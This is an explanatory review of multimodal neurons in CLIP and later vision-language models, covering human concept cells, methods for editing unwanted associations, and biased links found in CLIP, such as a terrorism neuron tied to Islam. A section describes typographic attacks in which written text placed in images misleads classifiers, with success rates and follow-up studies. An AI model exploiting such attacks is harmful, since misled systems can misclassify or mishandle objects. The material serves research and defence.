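# Multimodal neurons and the editing of unwanted associations in neural networks

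## What is a multimodal neuron, and what would it mean to edit one?

A multimodal neuron is a unit inside a neural network that responds to the same concept in more than one form, such as a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described such units in CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, and compared them with cells that neuroscientists had already found in the human brain. Editing a multimodal neuron means changing the network at or near that unit to weaken or remove a particular link between concepts. People want such edits because networks learn unwanted links from their training data, such as one between a religion and terrorism.

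A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. When researchers write that a neuron "responds to" spiders, they mean that its activation is high on inputs that involve spiders and low on most others.

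### Concept cells in the human brain

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted thin electrodes to find where the seizures began, and chose their locations only on clinical grounds. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for long-term memory. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a neuron fire. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had made a neuron fire. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed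 a key to report whether it showed a human face.

The electrodes picked up 993 units, some of them single cells and others small clusters that the recording could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a responsive unit reacted on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. Fifty-one units responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and stayed nearly silent for almost everything else, including photographs of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her printed name. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a name and a face.

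In a third patient, a cluster of cells fired for the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The two buildings look alike, so the cells could have been responding to their shape or to the patient's belief about which building was pictured. The response to the written name is better evidence for the belief, because the words don't look like the building.

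Four years later, the same group tested spoken names as well as pictures and written names. *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues, 2009) reports single neurons that responded to one individual in all three forms. This invariance grew stronger along the chain of areas within the medial temporal lobe, and such a response could form within a day or two. One hippocampal neuron fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* later added smell, describing a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, its smell and the written word.

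In the paper that reported the Aniston cell, Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the idea that the brain keeps one cell per person. Neuroscientists half-jokingly call this idea the "grandmother cell", a term Jerry Lettvin introduced in 1969. Some of the units in the study responded to more than one person or object. A cell with one known trigger could easily have others, because a session of about half an hour could cover only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. The researchers also found triggers quickly, using about a hundred pictures. This suggests that each cell has several triggers, since they would have been very lucky to find a cell's only trigger among the thousands of things a person knows.

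Zimmer (2009) reported in *Discover* that the group later calculated that any given image activates about 0.1% of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, roughly a million cells, and that each cell responds to a few dozen images. They call this a sparse code. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) distinguishes this from grandmother-cell coding.

Roy (2013) rejected the denial in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, arguing that grandmother cells are common in the brain and counting among them cells that respond to whole categories such as faces or houses. He also cited an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients saw two pictures laid over each other and tried to bring one forward by thinking about it, while the firing of four of their own neurons controlled the display. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials. This is good evidence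 that a cell can respond to a concept without a matching picture, but it does not show that the cell responds only to that concept, which is what Quian Quiroga's group disputes. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how strictly one defines "grandmother cell". Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, also qualify the claim of invariance by describing cells whose code for a face depends on visual features.

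Single cells can also encode associations. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, without Aniston in it. Destroying that one cell would hardly have erased Aniston from the patient's memory, because many other cells respond to her, and it might have disturbed something to do with Kudrow. Anyone who edits an artificial network also risks leaving the target in place and disturbing something related to it.

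### How CLIP learns from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. In each training batch of 32,768 real pairs, CLIP compares every image with every caption, about a billion combinations in all. It scores each combination by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training then adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower.

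Anything that helps to match a picture with its caption can enter the vectors, including the scenery, the style and any writing in the image, because this procedure doesn't mark which object is important. Radford and colleagues list reading text in pictures among the skills that CLIP acquired during training. If captions on the internet often mention two things together, a vector that reflects this pattern will help with the matching, whether or not people would approve of the link.

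The same comparison lets CLIP classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each possible answer, usually from the template "A photo of a {label}.", and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. The template helps because a label alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine) and because the captions in the training data were rarely single words. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training pictures, matching the original ResNet-50, an older classifier trained on 1.28 million of them. CLIP did poorly on some specialised tasks, including counting objects and detecting tumours in tissue.

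The last step of the classification turns similarities into probabilities and magnifies small differences, so a modest association inside the model can change the answer. Suppose a picture of a teapot scores 0.30 with the caption for "teapot", 0.24 with "kettle" and 0.22 with "piano". CLIP multiplies the scores by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total. At a factor of 100, the teapot gets a probability of 99.7%. If something else in the picture raised the score for "piano" from 0.22 to 0.31, the answer would change to piano, with a probability of 73%.

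Text prompts do not bring out everything that the model's activations contain. Researchers look for the rest with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the activations that the unchanged model produces for labelled examples. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tested, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below such a probe. A probe is therefore useful for checking an edit, since it can detect an association that no longer shows in the model's answers. However, it shows only that the information is present, and researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

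### A neuron in a transformer

The text side of CLIP is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and some versions of its image side are too. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately.

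Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that a feed-forward layer acts like a store of patterns with a response attached to each. Every neuron in it has two vectors of weights. The key, *k*, determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value, *v*, determines what the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. If bias terms are left out, the layer's output for an input *x* is the sum over all its neurons of

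ReLU(*x* · *k*) × *v*

where *x* · *k* means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.

For example, if the stream holds just three numbers, *x* = (1, 2, 0), and the neuron's key is (0.5, 1, −1), the match is 0.5 + 2 + 0 = 2.5. This is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the activation is 2.5. If the value vector is (0, 0.4, −0.2), the neuron adds 2.5 times that, or (0, 1, −0.5), and the stream becomes (1, 3, −0.5). On a token with *x* = (0, −1, 2), the match would be −3, so the activation would be zero and the neuron would add nothing.

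Real layers do this with thousands of neurons. A layer usually has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The language model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 neurons in each of 16 layers. They sampled 160 of these neurons and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in the texts and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. Some value vectors also had a plain effect. One neuron in the fifteenth layer made the model more likely to predict the word "part". That was the right next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron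 most, including one that broke off after "owing in large".

Two other findings of the study are less encouraging for editing single neurons. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a typical neuron did not belong to one concept alone. This problem has led researchers to look for better units than neurons. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked word for the layer as a whole differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

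### Which associations people want removed

A stereotype associates a group of people with a job, a trait or a crime. Goh and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on word vectors whose title gives an example: man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. The association may reflect real frequencies in the training text, but people still object to it because a model that applies it to an individual treats that person unfairly. Training on more data of the same sort will not remove it.

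The problem with a background shortcut is accuracy. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs of gulls show them over the sea and five on land. A classifier that has learned to rely on water will get the first 95 right and the other five wrong. This failure is easy to miss in the overall score, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Here that subgroup is the gulls on land, and the accuracy is zero.

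Finally, a model can mistake a written word for the object in the picture. If a teapot has a note on it with the word "piano", a model that has learned to read from captions may label the teapot a piano. Goh and colleagues confirmed that such typographic attacks work on CLIP, both with text prompts and with linear probes. This association is awkward to remove because reading is a useful skill, and the edit should stop the model from classifying the teapot by the note while leaving it able to read the note.

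### What an edit changes, and how to judge it

Ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what depends on it. In the toy case, zeroing the neuron leaves the stream at (1, 2, 0). Steering adds to the activation or rescales it while the model runs. Adding 2 raises the toy neuron's activation to 4.5 and moves the stream to (1, 3.8, −0.9). In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on language models that also take in sound. For steering, they averaged the activations on written descriptions of one label, subtracted the average for another label, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a recording.

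Removing a direction works on the whole stream instead of on one neuron. Suppose the second entry of the toy stream stands for the unwanted concept. Removing that direction turns (1, 3, −0.5) into (1, 0, −0.5). The neuron contributed only 1 of the 3 units in that entry, so the removal also erases the 2 units that came from other parts of the network. Removing the direction is therefore more thorough than ablating the neuron, but also more likely to damage something else.

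A weight edit changes the stored numbers. Replacing the neuron's value vector with (0, 0, −0.2) would give (1, 2, −0.5). The neuron would still detect its pattern but would no longer add anything to the second entry. The change applies to every input and is included in any copy of the edited model.

Any of these changes counts as a successful edit only if it removes the association, including in examples the researchers did not use to make the edit. For multimodal neurons, researchers need to test several forms of input, because an edit based on photographs may leave the same association in place for written words. A linear probe can show whether the information remains in the activations when it no longer appears in the model's answers.

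An edit must also preserve related abilities. A model that no longer ties a religion to terrorism should still answer questions about the religion and about terrorism. Lin and colleagues ran a check of this sort when they zeroed the neurons for one task, such as recognising emotion in a voice, and looked at whether that task failed before unrelated ones did. Side effects can be hard to find because nobody can test everything a large model does, and a high average score may hide damage to a rare skill.

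The change must also last. Ablation and steering end when someone runs the model without the extra code that applies them. A weight edit is saved in the model's weights file, but further training alters the weights and may bring the association back.

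## What did researchers find in the neurons of CLIP?

Goh and colleagues found that most of the neurons they sampled near the end of CLIP's image side responded to a recognisable subject, such as a person, a part of the world or an emotion. Many of these neurons were multimodal. They also responded, more weakly, to things that people associate with the subject. Some of these associations are harmless, such as breakfast for a neuron that detects morning, but others are harmful, such as Islam for a neuron that detects terrorism.

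The researchers looked at four versions of CLIP and focused on a mid-sized one, RN50x4. Its image side is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the picture. The neurons they describe are among the about 2,560 in its last convolutional layer. The image side never receives the caption, so a neuron there can respond to the word "spider" only when the word appears as writing in the picture. The researchers also examined an earlier model that had learned to write captions instead of matching them to pictures. Its neurons looked similar, which suggests that training tasks other than CLIP's can also produce them.

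### How the researchers examined a neuron

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run many pictures through the model and look at the ones that activate it most. Goh and colleagues did this, and also made pictures of English words to see which words each neuron responded to.

Feature visualisation creates a picture instead of finding one. A program adjusts the pixels step by step so that the neuron's activation rises, and the result gives an idea of what the neuron detects. This works badly for a neuron with several facets, such as one that responds to a face, a logo and a name, because the program tends to blend them into nonsense or to draw only one. The researchers therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which pulls the picture towards a chosen theme. For the theme of faces, they collected pictures of faces and trained a linear probe on a lower layer to tell them from ordinary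 pictures. The program then searched for the picture *x* with the highest value of

*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of lower-layer activations, *f* is the rest of the path to the neuron, and *w* contains the probe's weights. The gradient ∇*f* shows how much the neuron's activation would rise with a small increase in each lower-layer activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's own activation. The second rewards signs of a face only if they also raise the neuron's activation.

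Suppose two lower-layer activations that signal a face each equal 3 and have a probe weight of 1, but only one of them affects the neuron, with a gradient of 0.5. The second term is then 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 1.5. Without the gradient it would be 6, and half of that would come from the activation that does not affect the neuron. The researchers tried the formula without the gradient and got much worse pictures. They also had trouble making feature visualisation work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why.

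For a few neurons, the researchers studied the whole range of activations. They divided the range into equal steps and collected a fixed number of pictures for each. Filling the extremes required running millions of pictures through the model. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, labelled more than 1,500 pictures this way. Hiding the activations prevented him from fitting the labels to the result, although the researchers' guesses about the neuron had influenced the choice of categories.

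Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons to estimate how many have a clear subject. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic (responding to several unrelated subjects), and could not yet interpret the other 6%. Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to subjects with similar names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%. This range reflects only the small sample size, and a stricter judge might have accepted fewer neurons.

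### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

Neuron 244 responds to photographs of real spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of Spider-Man, and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a face-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons, rather than a neuron for each person. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They think people who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions are more likely to get a neuron. The data came from 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

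Researchers labelled about 650 pictures that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. Activation has no natural unit, so they measured it in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures had to do with Trump, including caricatures and effigies. His political symbols also activated the neuron, and people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly.

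These plots show how many of the pictures at a given activation involve Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump activate the neuron. The researchers therefore searched for photographs of 11 public figures giving a speech at a microphone and measured the neuron's response to each person. The responses roughly matched the researchers' intuition of how closely people connect each figure with Trump.

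Some pictures pushed the neuron's activation below zero, including pictures of the rapper Eminem, the video game *Fortnite* and Martin Luther King Jr. Only four of the labelled pictures concerned black or gay rights, so the researchers ran a further test. They searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top pictures for each term without looking at the activations, so they could not have picked pictures to suit the result. The sample was small, but these twenty pictures reliably produced activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. These negative values have limited practical effect because ReLU turns them all into zero before the next stage of the model receives them.

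Other person neurons have associations that few people would want. The Hitler neuron responds to his face and to Nazi symbols, but also to German food.

### Regions of the world

Region neurons respond to the names of countries and cities, and to architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the region's most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5% of the layer, the five most activating words were all geographic. Goh and colleagues estimate the share of region neurons at about 4%, because this count misses neurons that respond to words that only imply a region, such as "hockey" for Canada. With a looser definition, the share could be as high as 8%.

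CLIP covers the world's regions and writing systems unevenly. RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, and the researchers had feared there would be fewer because the captions were in English. Yet only about 4% of its region neurons concern Africa, which by their figures has about 15% of the world's population. The model can match some French, German and Spanish words to their meanings, but the researchers found no such case for words in Arabic, Chinese or other non-Latin scripts. These scripts only activate the neuron for the region, so a picture of a harmless Arabic sentence can trigger the model's other associations with that region.

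The researchers labelled more than 400 pictures for one of the African neurons. They call it the East Africa neuron, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a West African country. At high activations, most of the pictures showed flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, they mostly showed people of African descent. The researchers suggest that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, whereas a person's apparent ethnicity is weak evidence present in every picture of people.

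Researchers can therefore miss an association if they look only at the strongest examples. The top pictures for this neuron would suggest that it detects flags and country names, and the link with ethnicity appears only among weaker examples. A neuron for mental illness similarly responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "psychology", and more weakly to pictures of drugs and to sad or stressed faces.

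A weak response can still affect the model's answer. Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation adds 0.002 to the similarity between a picture and a caption. An activation of 30 would add 0.06, and an activation of 5 would add only 0.01. But at CLIP's largest scaling factor of 100, an extra 0.01 multiplies the caption's odds against any other caption by *e*, or about 2.7. A neuron that responds weakly to an ethnic group could change a close decision on many ordinary photographs of people.

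### How neurons combine

To test how much a few neurons can do, Goh and colleagues built a small ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP's last convolutional layer, using only three neurons per category on average. The right category was among its top five answers for 56.4% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guesses among 1,000 categories. This accuracy is poor for a modern classifier, but it shows that single neurons contain a lot of usable information. The classifier also reused neurons across related categories. A bird neuron counted as evidence for magpies, jays and albatrosses, and a neuron for strings counted as evidence for violins and banjos.

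When CLIP classifies pictures with captions, the caption supplies the weights. If *x* is the list of neuron activations for a picture and *t* is the caption's vector, the score is approximately

(*x* · *W t*) / (|*x*| |*t*|)

where *W* is a fixed table of numbers and the bars stand for the length of a vector. For any one caption, *W t* gives one weight per neuron. The formula is only an approximation, because it treats an attention step between the neurons and the final score as if it were linear.

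The researchers used these weights to find out how CLIP represents emotions, since there are far more English words for emotions than there are emotion neurons. They took captions such as "i am feeling jealous", calculated the weights for each and kept the few neurons that best distinguished one emotion from the others. They also removed by hand some neurons that responded to pairs of letters or words. The results read like sums:

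- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

To check the sums, the researchers took the most important neuron in each, raised its activation while the model processed a blank picture, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. This is evidence that the neuron affects the score and does not just accompany the emotion. However, they tested only one neuron per sum, and a blank picture contains nothing else that could interfere.

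Some sums contained neurons for sensitive subjects. The sum for "accepted" included an LGBT neuron, the one for "confident" a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" a neuron for Asian culture. In these cases, CLIP scores a person's emotion partly by features that have nothing to do with it. A neuron that is harmless on its own can therefore contribute to an unwanted association, depending on its weight for a given caption.

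An association can also have no neuron of its own. When the researchers combined the neurons that responded to Russia on a map, the combination responded strongly to Pepe the frog, a cartoon character that became a symbol of white nationalism in the United States. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the announcement published alongside the article, reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco. However, the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination such as "California" plus "city". They believe that the information is somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction. A search of single neurons would miss any association stored this way.

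In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) later measured how neurons affect CLIP's output through the attention layers that follow them. They found that each neuron had a significant effect on less than 2% of pictures. Zeroing a neuron may therefore change nothing on most test pictures, so an average score would be a poor measure of whether the edit worked.

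### Terrorism, immigration and race

Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another neuron responds to both illegal immigration and Latin America.

A link found in one neuron might not hold across the rest of the layer, so the researchers compared the whole layer's activations for pictures of different words. They first subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words from the activations for each word. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest they saw between "Terrorist" and any word that did not contain "terror".

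The researchers subtracted the average because all the pictures showed black text on a white background, which makes any two of them look similar to the model. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the average over all words is (10, 2, 2), where the 10 comes from the black text on white. Three words produce (10, 4, 3), (10, 3, 4) and (10, 1, 4). The first word's cosine similarity is 0.99 with the second and 0.96 with the third, so both look like near matches. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 2, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (0, −1, 2), and the first word's similarity is now 0.8 with the second and 0 with the third. In CLIP, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" scored about 0.98 before the subtraction, which would greatly exaggerate the link between them.

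Two words can also be close together in this layer because they are spelled similarly. The nearest neighbours of "France", for example, include "Francis" as well as "Paris". Spelling is unlikely to explain why "Terrorist" and "Muslims" are close, since the two words don't look alike. The test used only pictures of words, so it does not show how CLIP responds to a photograph of a Muslim person or a mosque.

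*MultiModal Bias* (2023) provides some evidence on this by measuring whether CLIP places pictures of one group closer to unpleasant phrases than pictures of another. CLIP placed pictures representing Islam and Judaism closer to unpleasant phrases than those representing Christianity, and pictures of Arab, Chinese and Mexican people closer than those of Americans. This agrees with what Goh and colleagues saw in the neurons, but a score for the whole model cannot show which neurons are responsible.

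OpenAI's announcement also reports that neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It describes neuron 1895 as a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, whereas the article describes a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East. If these are the same neuron, the label matters for editing, because zeroing it would make the model worse at recognising whichever of the two it mainly detects.

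Goh and colleagues did not try to remove any of these associations. The closest they came was raising the activations of emotion neurons in the test on blank pictures. They also pointed out that a neuron for a sensitive subject does not necessarily make a model prejudiced. For example, CLIP's neuron for hate speech and sexual content might help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it.

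OpenAI expected the biases to remain in the system whether people used CLIP as it was or trained it further. It warned that many biased behaviours would be hard to predict, and therefore hard to measure and correct. To help others study the problem, the company released the weights of RN50x4 and of a second model, RN101, and published visualisations of every neuron in RN50x4.

### Typographic attacks

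Goh and colleagues first tried typographic attacks by hand. They put wrong labels on several common items, and the label often became the classification.

To measure how often this works, they used a program to write the attack text onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It placed the text at the same eight positions each time, in the same style of lettering. An attack succeeded if the target category became the model's top answer, and the researchers did not count pictures that CLIP had already assigned to that category. Without any text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. The results for four of the targets were:

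| Target category | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article's text gives the best success rate as 97%, with about 7% of the pixels changed, but the highest figure in its table is 95.4%. The article does not explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because the table gives the specific target and text for it.

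The researchers found some of the attack texts by looking at neurons. One neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and one that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash" and "garbage". They found other texts, including "shark", "pizza" and "iPod", by trying the short names of ImageNet categories. The attacks with "trash", "meow" and "$$$" are more useful for studying associations, because they work through something the model has linked to the target rather than through the target's name. But adding text to a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once, so a successful attack does not show that the neuron used to find the text causes the error.

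In one example, CLIP gave a photograph of a chihuahua a 17.5% probability of being a chihuahua and split most of the rest among other dog breeds. Writing the word "pizza" across the picture eight times raised the probability of pizza to 83.7%.

Goh and colleagues compared this with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They gave the same task to CLIP, which cannot take longer over a hard case as people can, and it made a very large number of errors.

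*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the problem on a larger scale, using 1,162 photographs of objects with a handwritten note beside them, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". For comparison, the researchers covered the writing in each photograph with the colour of the note. The model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. OpenAI's RN50 version of CLIP chose the object 97.76% of the time with the writing covered, but only 36.61% of the time with it visible, which is worse than the 50% it would get by guessing. Across 99 models of this type, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

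Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced the handwriting with the same words in a computer font, and accuracy fell by an average of 36 points. They regard digital text as a good substitute for handwriting in research, but judging by their figures, it seems to make the attacks look somewhat stronger than they would be with real notes.

The size of a model did not predict how well it resisted the notes, but its training data made a large difference. Models with the same design chose the object in 68% to 92% of the photographs, depending on the dataset. One of the weaker results, 71%, came from a dataset whose makers had used an OpenAI CLIP model to select well-matched pictures and captions. The researchers think that this selection passed on CLIP's weakness to the new model. CLIP may well select pictures that contain the caption's words, and a model trained on many such pictures would learn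 to rely on writing too.

Models that combine an image encoder with a language model varied widely. LLaVA 13B, which uses an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, fell from 98.88% to 58.00%. Two commercial models fell much less. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, dropped from 99.31% to 91.13%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, dropped from 99.48% to 96.82%. The researchers attribute part of this resistance to larger language models. Replacing LLaVA's image encoder with one that had resisted the notes better brought no clear gain and lowered the model's overall performance.

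Text can mislead a model without naming the target, as "$$$" had already shown. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes a systematic search for unrelated text and graphic symbols that mislead vision-language models. Some combinations succeeded every time, and attacks found on one model worked on others with up to 90% effectiveness. An edit that only weakens the link between a written name and its object would leave these other links in place. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the problem in household robots, using stickers with printed words. A robot that misreads an object may pick up the wrong thing. Researchers have also begun to develop defences that change the model itself, as in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025).

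## Do language models given images or sound develop such neurons?

Language models that receive images or sound contain multimodal neurons, although researchers define them in different ways. CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, which directly encouraged shared neurons to form. Researchers next studied language models that had first learned only from text and were given pictures or sound later.

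### A language model that never trained on pictures

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a model that combined BEIT, an image encoder trained only on images, with GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer, which other researchers had trained on captioned images, connected the two. GPT-J's weights stayed frozen.

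BEIT divides a picture into 196 patches and turns each into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The linear layer converts each vector into one of 4,096 numbers, the length GPT-J uses for a token. GPT-J then receives the 196 vectors followed by the words "A picture of" and continues the sentence. The captions are about as good as those from a similar model that uses CLIP as its image encoder.

The researchers relate this model to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, which was whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. Experiments published in 2011 suggest that people cannot do this immediately after surgery, but learn it within days. In the captioning model, the link between pictures and words could arise in the linear layer, which might already turn patches into something like words, or it could arise inside GPT-J.

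To find out, Schwettmann and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions written by people. They looked up the five tokens closest to each vector the linear layer produced. For one patch of a snowboarding photograph, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". They rated the tokens with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well text fits a picture. The tokens scored 19.17 on average, tokens closest to random vectors scored 19.22, and nouns from the human captions scored 27.89.

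The researchers concluded that the translation into words happens inside GPT-J. The vectors must still contain information about the picture, because GPT-J has no other access to it. But the vectors are not close to the embeddings of words that describe the picture, so someone editing the model who searched the linear layer's output for the word "horse" would probably not find it.

To find the neurons responsible, the researchers let the model write a caption and took its first noun, such as "horse". They then gave every neuron in GPT-J's feed-forward layers a score for its contribution to that noun at each patch:

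*g* = *Z* × ∂*y*/∂*Z*

Here *Z* is the neuron's weighted sum before the activation function, and *y* is the noun's logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. The gradient ∂*y*/∂*Z* shows how much the logit would rise with a small increase in *Z*. A neuron gets a high score only if its sum is large and the noun's logit depends on it. The score estimates how far the logit would fall without the neuron. Removing GPT-J's neurons one at a time would take 458,752 runs for each picture, whereas a single backward pass through the network gives all the scores.

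The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough. Suppose *Z* is 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit. GPT-J uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, which turns 2 into 1.95, so zeroing the neuron would lower the logit by 0.98. The score is 1.09 because it uses the slope at 2 all the way down to zero. The error can be larger when later layers react to the change.

A neuron's value vector shows which words the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and promotes words such as "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly English words, while the others promoted mostly fragments or punctuation. The neurons' word lists scored 23.43 on CLIPScore with the right picture and 21.74 with a random one. GPT-J's full captions scored 23.62.

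Schwettmann and colleagues also checked whether the neurons respond to the part of the picture that shows the object. For 12 kinds of object, the patches where these neurons were most active matched the object's outline better than the patches where random neurons from the same layers were most active. In a test with ten categories of picture, neurons chosen for one category were more active on pictures from that category than on the others. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

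The main causal test was to zero the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total. This lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while zeroing the same number of random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The model therefore depends on the high-scoring neurons to produce the noun. However, the researchers had chosen these neurons for their estimated effect on that noun, and the 80% figure does not measure how much the ablation harmed the prediction of other words.

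Some of the neurons probably help with captions in general. The study's supplement lists the 20 highest neuron scores for each of seven photographs. Judging by the words the neurons promote, the photographs show subjects as different as food, tennis and open water. One neuron in layer 9, which promotes fragments such as "lihood", appears in five of the seven lists. Zeroing it to remove one concept would probably affect captions about many other concepts.

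The frozen weights are the most important part of this design for unwanted associations, because GPT-J learned from text alone which words each neuron promotes. A stereotype in that text could therefore enter the model's descriptions of pictures even if no picture in the caption data showed it, and filtering the pictures would not remove it.

### Sorting neurons by what activates them

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether picture tokens, text tokens or both activate a neuron, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on a caption. The study covers the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of LLaVA 1.5 and repeats the work on another vision-language model, InternVL 2.5.

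They ran about 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions through each model and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. They then rescaled each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10. An example counted as visually active if the neuron's activation exceeded 2 on more than four picture tokens, and as textually active if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens. The probability that a neuron was visual, textual, multimodal or "unknown" was the share of its 50 examples that were active only visually, only textually, in both ways or in neither.

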